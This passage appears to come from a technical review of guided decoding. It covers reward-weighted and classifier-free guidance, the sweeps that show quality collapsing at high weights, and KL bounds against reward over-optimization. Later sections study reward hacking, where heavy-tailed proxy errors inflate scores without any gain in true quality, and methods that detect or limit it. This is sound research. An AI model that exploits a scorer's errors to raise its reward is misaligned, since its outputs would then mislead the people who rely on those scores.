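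*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* has a similar sweep, with full numbers. The model LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion parameters, writes 30 candidates for each sentence of an image caption, and the program keeps the one with the highest value of

w × (score for avoiding invented objects) + (1 − w) × (score for naming the objects present)

The table shows results for 5,000 images from the COCO collection. It gives invented objects as a percentage of the objects mentioned, and coverage as the percentage of real objects that the caption names.

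| w | Invented objects | Coverage | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 15.1% | 81.3% | 90 |
| 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% | 109 |
| 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% | 105 |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% | 98 |
| 0.75 | 4.8% | 76.8% | 96 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% | 96 |

As in the toxicity sweep, the trade-off gets worse as w rises. Raising w from 0 to 0.25 reduces invented objects by 16.5 points and coverage by 3.7 points. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduces invented objects by only 0.8 points and coverage by 2.6. At w = 0.25, the captions have fewer invented objects and better coverage than those from unguided decoding.

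At w = 0, the program invents more objects than it does without guidance. The coverage score has no penalty for objects that aren't in the picture, so a sentence with many guesses scores well. In one caption of an autumn hillside, the program added a train car, several people and a bridge. This is a familiar kind of over-optimization, in which guidance damages a quality that the scorer doesn't measure. The newer Llama 3.2 Vision, with 11 billion parameters, showed a milder form of the same pattern. Its rate of invented objects was 5.8% without guidance, 6.9% at w = 0 and 4.4% at w = 1.

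The weight w mainly sets the direction of the guidance, although the paper calls it a guidance strength. The program keeps the best of 30 candidate sentences at every value of w, so the bound on KL divergence stays at 2.4 nats per sentence. The number of candidates sets the strength, and invented objects kept falling as that number rose from 3 to 30. The candidates are ordinary sentences from the base model, which probably protects fluency, but the main results include neither perplexity nor diversity.

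The largest base model in these experiments was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2, from 2023. The results support the general shape of the curves on small and medium-sized models, but a user of a current large model would need to run a new sweep to choose a guidance weight.

### Where the curves turn

The weights below are comparable only between rows with the same scorer.

| Sweep | Range | Target attribute | Fluency or other cost |
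|---|---|---|---|
| RAD, toxicity, GPT-2 Large | 10–300 | Still improving at 300 | Perplexity climbs quickly above 100 |
| RAD, positive sentiment, GPT-2 Large | 10–60 | Still improving at 60, slowly after 30 | Perplexity climbs from the start |
| RAD, toxicity, LLaMA 7B–65B | 20–500 | Still improving at 500 | Perplexity and variety worsen sharply between 200 and 500 |
| ARGS, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B | 0.5 upwards | Guiding reward peaks near 1.5 | Coherence holds at 1, then falls |
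| ARGS, Tulu 2 | 0.4 and 1.5 reported | – | Gibberish at 1.5, none at 0.4 |
| ARGS, Qwen3-8B | 0.5–2 | Guiding reward still rising at 2 | Judged quality falls above 0.5 |
| Controlled decoding, helpfulness, PaLM 2-XXS | Up to 10 nats | Little gain token by token | Sweep ends before any collapse |
| Image captions, LLaVA-1.5 | w from 0 to 1 | Most invented objects gone by 0.25 | Coverage falls below the unguided level between 0.25 and 0.5 |

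## How does the classifier-free guidance scale behave in images and in text?

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) steers a model by exaggerating the difference between its predictions with and without a condition, such as a class label or a prompt. It needs no reward model, but raising its scale has much the same effect as raising the guidance weight λ. A small increase usually improves the output, while a large one makes images less varied and text much less fluent.

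### From classifier guidance to classifier-free guidance

CFG comes from work on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to real images, from a trace to enough to hide the image completely, and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. The predicted noise is proportional to the negative gradient of the noisy image's log-probability, so removing it moves the image towards more probable ones. A conditional model also receives a condition, such as the label "malamute".

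In 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol used classifier guidance to make images from diffusion models sharper and easier to recognise. At each step, they added the gradient of a separate classifier's log-probability for the wanted label. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) raised two objections to this method. The first was that the classifier has to work on noisy images, so ordinary ready-made classifiers can't be used. The second was that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, so the improved results might come from fooling classifiers, including the one used to compute the usual measures of image quality.

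Their alternative uses a single network for both predictions. In training, they blank out the label at random, and doing so for 10% or 20% of the images worked better than 50%. At each step of generation, the network runs once with the label and once without it, and the program combines the results:

guided prediction = unconditional + γ × (conditional − unconditional)

At γ = 1 this is the ordinary conditional prediction. Above 1, it goes past the conditional prediction in the same direction.

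Bayes' rule shows what this does to the probabilities. For an image or text x and a condition c,

log p(x|c) − log p(x) = log p(c|x) − log p(c)

The left side is the difference that CFG exaggerates. On the right, log p(c) is the same for every x, so normalising removes it. Adding γ times the difference to log p(x) therefore gives the distribution

p_γ(x|c) ∝ p(x|c) × p(c|x)^(γ−1)

Classifier-free guidance is reward tilting of the conditional model, with log p(c|x) as the score and a guidance weight of λ = γ − 1. The classifier p(c|x) is implicit, derived from the ratio of the model's conditional and unconditional probabilities. Ho and Salimans point out that for a real network this classifier may not exist, because the difference between two noise predictions need not be the gradient of any classifier.

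Ho and Salimans use w for γ − 1 and write the rule as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional.

| γ | w | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Ignores the condition |
| 1 | 0 | Ordinary conditional model, no guidance |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Adds half the implied classifier's log-probability |
| 2 | 1 | Adds all of it |
| 5 | 4 | Adds it four times |

The letter in a formula doesn't identify the convention. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (Zhao and Schwing, 2025) writes w for γ, so a w of 1 there means no guidance. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (Dilip, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses λ for w in one formula and for γ in another. The safest check is to find which value reproduces the unguided conditional model.

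### Why CFG misses the tilted distribution

The tilted distribution describes finished images, but CFG combines predictions for noisy ones. Tilting before adding noise gives a different result from tilting afterward.

An example with a single number in place of an image shows the difference. Suppose the conditional distribution is normal with variance 1, and the unconditional distribution is normal with the same mean and variance 4. Tilting combines the reciprocals of the variances, so γ = 2 gives 2 × 1 − 1 × ¼ = 1.75, or a variance of 0.57. Adding noise of variance 1 should raise this to 1.57. But CFG combines the noisy distributions, whose variances are 2 and 5. This gives 2 × ½ − 1 × ⅕ = 0.8, or a variance of 1.25, so CFG's target distribution at this noise level is too narrow.

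The error builds up over the steps. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the finished samples have a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.57. At γ = 3, the variance is 0.06 instead of 0.40. Both predictions are exact in this example, so a better network would not restore the lost variety. Zhao and Schwing cite several recent proofs that CFG does not, in general, sample from the tilted distribution.

Text has the same problem in another form. Suppose a text can open with A or B, and the two are equally likely with and without the prompt. After A, the prompt makes no difference. After B, the next token is X with a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.5 without it. Applying CFG to one token at a time leaves A and B at 50% each, whatever the scale. Tilting whole texts at γ = 2 also multiplies the probability of B by

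0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64

which raises it to 62%. At γ = 3 it would be 74%. The missing factor is the look-ahead that token-by-token reward guidance also leaves out. It equals 1 when γ is 1, so only the unguided model is exact.

### Quality and variety in images

Ho and Salimans trained models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and generated 50,000 images at each guidance scale. They evaluated the images with two measures that depend on an image classifier. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and it rises when images look wrong or lack variety. A higher inception score is better, and it rises when the classifier confidently assigns each image to a class and the images together cover many classes.

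| γ | FID, 64 × 64 pixels | Inception score, 64 × 64 | FID, 128 × 128 pixels | Inception score, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 54 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 93 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 21.03 | 226 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260 | 21.53 | 421 |

FID was best at a scale of 1.1 for the small images and 1.3 for the larger ones. By γ = 2 it was worse than without guidance at both sizes, while the inception score was still rising at γ = 5. According to the paper's text, FID decreases over this range, but in its tables FID increases. Strongly guided images of one class looked alike, and many had oversaturated colours.

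The rising inception score is weak evidence that the images looked better, because the score rises when images are classified more confidently, and the implied classifier increases that confidence. Ho and Salimans argue that CFG can't be an attack on a classifier, since it follows no classifier's gradient. That answers their original worry, but a picture can be easy to classify without being realistic. CFG also takes more compute, because the network runs twice per step. When the number of steps was halved to compensate, the best FID for the larger images was 3.02, slightly worse than the 2.97 of classifier guidance.

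Later theory is more specific about what guidance improves. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, prove for a broad class of data that CFG lowers the average of 1/p(c|x), the reciprocal of the classifier's probability for the wanted class. Samples with very low probabilities dominate this average. Suppose a classifier gives each of 99 pictures a 0.9 probability of being a dog, and gives one muddled picture 0.01. The average reciprocal is 2.1, and the muddled picture accounts for nearly half of it. Replacing that picture with one that scores 0.9 reduces the average reciprocal to 1.1, although the average probability rises by less than 0.01. The theorem therefore supports the view that guidance removes samples that hardly look like their class, but it doesn't guarantee realism or rule out a large loss of variety.

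Zhao and Schwing observed this on one-dimensional data with two classes, centred at −1 and 1. As the scale increased, the samples' paths bent further away from the boundary between the classes. Samples near a boundary are often failures, because those regions are hard for the model to learn, but some are legitimate unusual cases, and guidance steers away from both. When Zhao and Schwing used a poor classifier, classifier guidance put many samples in the wrong class even at a scale of 1. They saw a similar effect with CFG, so an implied classifier can misdirect samples as badly as a trained one.

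### Text written one token at a time

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to ordinary language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. These models need no special training for it because they can already continue a text without the prompt. At each token, the program runs the model with and without the prompt and combines the two sets of log-probabilities using the rule above.

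In the soup example, suppose the prompt asks for a favourable review. The fourth row is a stray fragment that has almost no chance of appearing with or without the prompt, but the model happens to give it a slightly higher probability with the prompt. All the probabilities are made up.

| Next token | Without prompt | With prompt (γ = 1) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
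| cold | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| fine | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| delicious | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| stray fragment | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.74 |

Up to γ = 2, guidance has the effect the user wants. By γ = 4, the model produces the stray fragment three times in four, because the prompt makes the fragment 100 times as likely and "delicious" only 4.4 times as likely. Such a ratio is unreliable when both probabilities are tiny, since an error too small to matter in either probability can still change the ratio a hundredfold.

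Sanchez and colleagues tested GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models and found that a scale of 1.5 improved results on a range of question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with this scale beat Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. The researchers describe the gains as equivalent to doubling the number of parameters. Since CFG also doubles the number of model runs per token, the saving is mostly in memory.

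Higher scales hurt performance on tasks that require many correct steps. When the models reasoned through mathematics problems before answering, a little guidance helped, but a lot made the reasoning worse and lowered accuracy. On programming problems, the smallest code model did slightly better at scales just above 1 and worse at high ones. For open-ended replies from a chat assistant, however, people judged how well each version followed a special instruction, such as a request for a particular style, and their preference for the guided version peaked at 75% at γ = 3.

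The difference probably depends on how much the right answer relies on the prompt. The last word of a LAMBADA passage is hard to guess without the passage, so exaggerating the passage's influence helps. In the middle of a calculation, the next token depends mostly on the previous line, which the model sees both with and without the prompt. The gap between the two predictions then has little to do with whether the token is correct, and multiplying it adds noise. CFG also lowered the entropy of the models' next-token predictions, which is useful when there is one right answer but makes attempts less varied when the model has several chances to find it.

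### Diffusion models that write text

Later experiments on diffusion language models, which refine all the tokens of a text together, measured quality over a wider range of guidance scales. Some of these models remove noise from word vectors, while others start with every token masked and fill in the masks over many steps.

Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a model of the first kind to paraphrase questions from Quora. Quality, measured as overlap with a reference paraphrase, was very poor at scales below 0.75. It improved above γ = 1, peaked on BLEU at γ = 2.5, and then fell. Self-BLEU, the overlap among five paraphrases of the same question, rose with the scale, so the paraphrases became more alike.

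The samples show both effects. For a question about a forgotten Gmail password, one output at a scale of 0.5 was "how do i l very from password?" At 2.5, the scale with the best BLEU, three of the five outputs were the same reasonable question, "how do i reset gmail password?", but another still had a broken word, "how do i reset myil password?"

Buzzard attributes the decline at high scales to the last steps, when the predictions with and without the source question have usually settled near the same word. The remaining difference between them is mostly error, and CFG multiplies it. In support of this, the predicted vectors ended up much further from any real word with a constant scale of 2.5 than without guidance.

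To avoid this, Buzzard tried two schedules that weaken guidance as the noise disappears. The first reduces the scale in a straight line:

scale at step t = γ × t/T

where t counts down from T to 0. The second makes the scale proportional to the standard deviation of the noise remaining. The linear schedule gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than the other at every point. It also reached a higher peak than a constant scale, with a starting value of 4, and its final vectors were as close to real words as those of the unguided model. But a constant scale was still better at some levels of variety. An odd feature of the linear schedule is that a starting value of 4 falls below 1 in the last quarter, where the rule weakens the influence of the source question. This probably costs little, since the two predictions mostly agree by then.

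Guidance added much less when the model already had another way to keep its predicted vectors near real words. Moving each vector to the nearest word at every step raised BLEU from 28.9 to 34.2. Also adding CFG at a scale of 3 raised it only to 34.8, while self-BLEU rose from 78 to 89. The absolute BLEU scores are too high in every setting because Buzzard gave the model the correct length of each answer.

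### A sweep from August 2026

Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) give the most detailed measurements of fluency in *Commitment Before Realization*. They had LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in masked tokens, write 64 tokens in 64 steps. The 13 tasks had requirements that a program can check, such as including certain keywords or avoiding commas. They tested nine guidance scales from γ = 1 to γ = 5 (w from 0 to 4), with 200 prompts per task and 24 samples per prompt. On seven tasks they also measured perplexity with GPT-2, using fresh samples. The table shows four of these seven tasks.

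| Task | Measure | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include 3 keywords | Perplexity | 43 | 32 | 37 | 45 | 124 |
| Include 3 keywords | Success | 69% | 86% | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| Include 10 keywords | Perplexity | 40 | 32 | 37 | 51 | 128 |
| Include 10 keywords | Success | 38% | 64% | 69% | 73% | 63% |
| Required length | Perplexity | 255 | 121 | 125 | 257 | 1,364 |
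| Required length | Success | 33% | 88% | 79% | 81% | 57% |
| Required sentiment | Perplexity | 84 | 31 | 36 | 53 | 132 |
| Required sentiment | Success | 59% | 67% | 65% | 64% | 58% |

Perplexity was lowest at γ = 1.5 (w = 0.5) on all seven tasks. At γ = 5 (w = 4), it was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum. By this measure, mild guidance made the text more fluent and strong guidance made it much less fluent.

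Some of the early improvement may come from lower variety, because guidance sharpens the model's predictions much as a lower temperature does. The later rise in perplexity suggests strange word choices, since repetitive loops would have lowered it.

The best scales for meeting the requirement and for staying fluent were similar on some tasks but not on others. For three keywords, length and sentiment, γ = 1.5 was best for both. For ten keywords, success was highest at γ = 3, 9 points above its level at γ = 1.5, but perplexity was 59% higher. Avoiding commas worked best at γ = 4.5. On the hardest task, success never exceeded 14% and was zero at γ = 3.5 and above.

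These averages also combine prompts that respond in opposite ways. Zhou and colleagues found that 62% of prompts needed guidance to succeed reliably, 23% succeeded without it, and 9% did worse at high scales with no compensating gain at lower ones. Most of the remainder failed at every scale. The shares were similar for Dream, another masked model with 7 billion parameters. A single scale for a whole task therefore leaves some prompts with too little guidance and others with too much. (Changing the scale during generation, or switching guidance off partway, is a subject for a later section.)

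The prediction that CFG moves away from can matter as much as the scale. Dilip and colleagues had diffusion models write without a prompt, so there was no condition to remove. They instead trained a small network to predict the output from the model's early layers, and guided the model away from the network's poor predictions. With their largest model, ELF-L, perplexity fell from 38 to 23 while the entropy of the text's vocabulary stayed at 5.40, the level of human web text. Because entropy did not fall, lower variety is a less likely explanation for the drop in perplexity than it was in the LLaDA sweep. The text still did not always make sense, and one guided sample with a perplexity of 25 included the claim that "more wealthy low-income families will face property tax cuts".

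### What carries over to reward-guided decoding

CFG and reward tilting have almost the same mathematics. Replacing log p(c|x) with a reward turns the CFG formula into the one for reward tilting, and Jiao and colleagues treat the two as cases of a single method for diffusion models. Zhou and colleagues show that, at any one step, the chance of eventual success changes with w at a rate equal to the covariance between the difference that CFG exaggerates and the chance of success after each possible choice. Increasing w slightly therefore helps when this covariance is positive. True reward followed the same rule in the third section, with the score in place of the difference.

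CFG also shows that text can collapse under guidance without a reward model. Flawed scores can still play a part, because the implied classifier is also a scorer, and the stray fragment in the soup example wins because of an error in it. The example with normal distributions is better evidence for the third section's point that a better scorer would not prevent all the damage, since its predictions are exact and the samples still come out far too narrow.

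A reward model can score long answers higher on every question because the human raters behind its training data preferred them. CFG adds no such bias, and makes long answers more likely only if the prompt itself does. But it can only strengthen what the model already associates with the prompt, so it can't supply a preference the model never learned.

Values of γ don't carry over to λ either. A scale of 1 always means the ordinary conditional model, and the implied classifier's score is always a log-probability, so γ = 1.5 can be a reasonable first guess for several models. Rewards have no common unit, so there is no equivalent value of λ. Most rewards are also unlikely to produce the improvement in fluency seen under mild CFG. CFG compares two predictions of a model that has learned what fluent text looks like, whereas a toxicity score contains little information about fluency. In the RAD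 toxicity sweep, perplexity rose with every increase in the weight.

A program can use both kinds of guidance. Padole, Awate and Bhattacharyya (2025) did so in *Improving Text Style Transfer using Masked Diffusion Language Models with Inference-time Scaling*, with a small masked model that rewrites complicated sentences in simpler words. Their reward was the similarity in meaning between the candidate and the original sentence, measured by a sentence-embedding model. At each of 64 steps, the program drew several candidates and kept the one with the highest reward. SARI compares the simplified sentence with both the original and reference simplifications, and LENS is a learned measure of the quality of simplified text.

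| Method | BLEU | SARI | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 41.5 | 31.6 | 29.0 |
| Reward search only | 44.6 | 32.4 | 30.7 |
| CFG only | 86.6 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Both | 87.4 | 49.2 | 48.0 |

Most of the improvement came from CFG, and the reward added a little in both cases. Copying the original sentence would get the highest reward here and could also score well on BLEU, because simplified sentences often share most of their words with the originals. The small gain in SARI, which gives less credit for copying, is therefore better evidence that the reward improved the text.

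## How far does staying close to the base model limit the damage?

Limiting KL divergence from the base model caps how far guidance can inflate the scorer's average error, as long as very large errors are rare enough in the base model's own text. The cap is useful at a few nats but close to useless at 80. Even a low cap doesn't guarantee that guidance improves the text.

### The ceiling on error

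Let e be the scorer's error on a finished text, meaning the score minus the true reward, measured from its average under the base model. The error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, for every number t,

log E_ref[ exp(t·e) ] ≤ t²σ²/2

where E_ref is the average over the base model's texts. Roughly, large errors are then no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

In the second section, λ times the expected value, minus the KL divergence, could never exceed log Z. The same holds with e in place of the value and t in place of λ, so for any policy π

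t·E_π[e] − KL ≤ log E_ref[ exp(t·e) ] ≤ t²σ²/2

and therefore E_π[e] ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

E_π[e] ≤ σ√(2·KL)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this bound for any reward function, and here we apply it to the error. The expected error can grow by at most 2σ at 2 nats, 4σ at 8 nats and 12.6σ at 80 nats. Choosing the best of four candidates at each of 128 tokens gives a KL divergence of at most about 80 nats. The bound holds for every policy with a given KL divergence, whatever the decoding method. If the error has somewhat heavier tails that fall off exponentially, the bound has an extra term, c·KL, where c is the scale of the tail. With σ and c both equal to 1, the error could grow by 12 at 8 nats instead of 4.

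The scale σ can be much larger than the error's standard deviation. In the rare-token example from the second section, the scorer overrates a worthless token by 1, and the base model writes that token 1% of the time. The standard deviation of the error is 0.10, but the smallest σ that satisfies the definition is 0.33. At λ = 10 the KL divergence is 4.48 nats, so the bound is 0.98, and the error grows by 0.98. Using the standard deviation in place of σ would have given a bound of only 0.30.

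The bound covers the error and leaves out the true reward. Since the gain in score is the gain in true reward plus the gain in error, the true reward rises by at least

gain in score − σ√(2·KL)

With σ = 1 and a KL divergence of 2 nats, a score gain of 3 guarantees a true gain of at least 1, but a score gain of 1.5 allows a true loss of up to 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, tilting whole responses raises the average score by the scores' standard deviation times √(2·KL), so the guaranteed true gain is positive only if that standard deviation is greater than σ.

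### Heavy-tailed errors

The main objection to relying on KL is that, if the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx), for every positive t.

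Their construction takes all the texts whose error exceeds a high threshold and raises their combined probability to a small value, while keeping the relative probabilities of the other texts the same. The table shows the result for an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

| Threshold | Chance under the base model | Chance under the policy | Rise in expected error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
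| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.002 |

At the KL divergence in the last row, a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 could rise by at most 0.07 on average. The policy in that row writes ordinary base-model text 9,999 times in 10,000, so its average true quality is almost the same as the base model's.

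The proof shows that such policies exist, but guided decoding may not find them. Suppose one text has a base probability of one in a billion and a score of 1,000, and all others score 0. Under reward tilting, its probability is 0.3% at λ = 0.015 and 98.6% at λ = 0.025, so at most fixed values of λ the model would write that text almost never or almost always. A program that adjusts λ to hold the KL divergence at 2 nats would make the model write it 11% of the time. Some fine-tuning software adjusts its KL coefficient this way, and Kwa and colleagues think this will probably produce almost no true gain when the error is heavy-tailed.

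Light tails are enough for a good outcome only if the error is also independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact for texts more than one standard deviation from average, and for the mediocre ones it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. A text with a very high score is then almost certainly a mediocre one with a lucky error, so no amount of selection lifts expected quality by more than one standard deviation. (They put the limit at no gain at all, but the calculation gives one standard deviation.)

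### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 passages written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama passages. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random strings followed the same pattern.

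The next experiment used a method designed to find adversarial prompts to search for strings that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that wrote this string 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and raise its average score by only 0.02.

This is decent evidence that those two models are not heavy-tailed in the range the samples cover. But 16,000 passages are too few to detect an error that occurs once in a million, and a policy allowed a few nats of KL divergence from the base model can make such an error common. The passages were also complete outputs, and a prefix scorer may have different tails on fragments. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall with broadly similar reward models, and Kwa and colleagues attribute this to dependence between error and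 quality. If they are right, the tails are not the main problem with current reward models, and a KL penalty alone can't explain why fine-tuning on human preferences works as well as it does.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post, presents the same theorems. A reader objected that training would have to sample the extreme texts, whose rewards would be obvious outliers. The post had called it "impossible" to distinguish such a policy from the base model by its outputs. The reply to the comment changed this to "difficult" but kept the concern for future training methods that people can't inspect. The objection is stronger for guided decoding, because the program computes every score itself and can log or reject an absurd one. Such a check would miss a flaw that adds a moderate amount to the scores of many texts.

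### Capping the score

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* also suggests limiting how much more likely any action can become than under the base model. If no text can become more than M times as likely, the average size of the error is at most M times its average under the base model, however heavy the error's tails are.

A cap on the score has this effect. When scores lie between 0 and B, tilting whole responses makes no response more than exp(λB) times as likely. Wang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is then at most λB, up to a constant. The identities in the second section give a tighter limit at low weights. The KL divergence grows at a rate of λ times the variance, and the variance of a score between 0 and B is at most B²/4, so

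KL ≤ λ²B²/8

For B = 2 and λ = 1, this limit is 0.5 nats, compared with 2 nats from the simpler limit. If the program tilts each token separately, the limit applies to each token, so the total over 128 tokens could reach 64 nats.

Staying close to the base model also preserves its faults. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user scores them 1 and 2, respectively. At λ = 1, the neutral response rises only to 23%. Changing the scores to 0 and 3 raises it to 69%, although with two responses this is the same as tripling the weight on the scores.

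With many responses, changing the scores can prevent a wildly overrated response from scoring higher than a good one, which a higher weight can't do. Wang and colleagues prove that, if scores are capped at B, the best scoring rule gives B to every response above a threshold that depends on the prompt, and 0 to every response below it. However, the proof assumes that the learned reward is the user's real preference, so it doesn't cover a scorer that puts bad text above the threshold.

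### When true reward rises and then falls

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies methods that generate complete responses and choose among them. It replaces each response's proxy score with its percentile u among the base model's responses, so u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and true reward becomes a function r(u).

According to the paper's main theorem, expected true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. The slope of r(u) at the two ends is supposed to determine which happens. If quality increases with the score at the low end and decreases at the high end, true reward rises and then falls. The paper calls the reverse pattern, a fall followed by a recovery, "reward grokking".

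The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose r(u) is 1 between the 40th and 60th percentiles and between the 98th and 99th, and 0 elsewhere. The expected true reward under best-of-n is 0.21 for n = 1, 0.22 for n = 2, 0.09 for n = 8, 0.25 for n = 69 and 0.05 for n = 300, so it peaks twice. It is safe to assume a single turning point only if quality itself has a single peak as the score increases. The slope at the bottom percentile also doesn't determine whether true reward rises or falls at first. If quality rises until the 10th percentile and then falls in a straight line to zero at the top, choosing the better-scoring of two responses lowers expected true reward from 0.50 to 0.37.

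As tilting gets stronger, true quality is certain to rise at first and eventually fall if two conditions hold. The score's percentile must covary positively with true quality in the base model's ordinary text, and quality must decrease as the score increases at the very top of its range. Many reward models plausibly meet both conditions, since their training makes them useful on ordinary answers but leaves them unreliable on extreme ones.

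### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Best-of-Poisson is the paper's way of sampling from something very close to the tilted distribution. The program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one more response than that number, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The density of the percentile it returns is

(μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1))

which has nearly the same shape as exp(λu), the tilted density. When the two have the same average percentile, their KL divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007 nats. The method tilts by percentile, so an outlier's raw score has no special influence. It costs about as much as best-of-n. An average of 51 responses gives 2.9 nats, as best-of-50 does.

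HedgeTune chooses the setting. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the point where the expected true reward stops rising. For best-of-n that point satisfies

∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0

Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one using a softmax of λ times their scores. Its expected true reward stops rising at the λ where the covariance between true reward and score percentile within each pool of n responses, averaged over pools, reaches zero.

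In the paper's toy example, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the best responses are at the 92nd percentile. Expected true reward under best-of-n is then proportional to n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)), which peaks between n = 12 and n = 13. On a scale where the best response is worth 1, a single response averages 0.19, the best of 12 averages 0.68 and the best of 80 averages 0.32.

In one of the paper's two experiments with language models, a small model wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and the experimenters reversed the proxy's ranking of the highest-scoring summaries. Even when only the top 5% of responses had misleading scores, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ beat best-of-n by 10% with about 50 or more candidates.

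The other experiment used learned proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. A larger reward model labelled the comparisons and supplied the true scores. The data covered 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. As n grew, true reward often rose and then fell, more sharply when the proxy had less training data or when a quarter of its labels were wrong. So label noise can worsen the decline as well as slow the proxy's learning, at least for proxies this small. With some proxies, true reward fell from the start, so it was best not to select among responses. With a suitable λ, true reward under soft best-of-n reached the peak and then stayed almost flat as n grew.

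HedgeTune needs true scores, which can come from people, a strong judge model or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. It needs them only once, but they must cover enough responses near the top. Selecting the best of 500 depends mostly on responses in the top 1%, and a sample of 1,000 contains about ten of those. The paper notes that an ordinary search over settings can also find a good one.

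### Penalising unfamiliar text more heavily

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Taking the average of the ratio itself gives a stricter measure, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call coverage:

C = E_π[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

If ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the base model's responses, the average size of the error under π is at most ε√C, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The only assumption this makes about tails is that ε is finite. In the three rows of the heavy-tail table, C is about 10,000, 100,000 and 10 million, so it is large for exactly the policies that KL fails to identify. Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any selection method and any C of at least 16, there is a case where the method falls short of some policy with coverage C by at least ε√C/4.

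For best-of-N, C can reach N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, and it keeps growing with N. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N does suffer from over-optimization when N is large. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises the chi-squared divergence, which is C − 1. Maximising the expected score minus such a penalty gives each response a weight proportional to

max(0, score − cutoff)

A response 1,000 points above the cutoff then gets 1,000 times the weight of one 1 point above it, instead of e⁹⁹⁹ times. The program draws responses from the base model and accepts or rejects them so that the output follows these weights.

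The guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism provably doesn't deteriorate as N grows. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, with the OASST reward model, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N grew. With InferenceTimePessimism, the proxy score stopped rising beyond a certain point, and accuracy didn't fall.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this penalty treats all unusual responses alike, including those that are unusual because they are good. Their method, caution, marks down individual responses that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state from a prompt and response, using only responses that the base model wrote. The prediction is accurate for familiar responses and poor for strange ones, so its squared error becomes a penalty:

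adjusted score = score − κ × squared prediction error

The table shows accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with OASST as the scorer. The peak is the highest accuracy over all values of N, and the other column gives accuracy at N = 512. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts.

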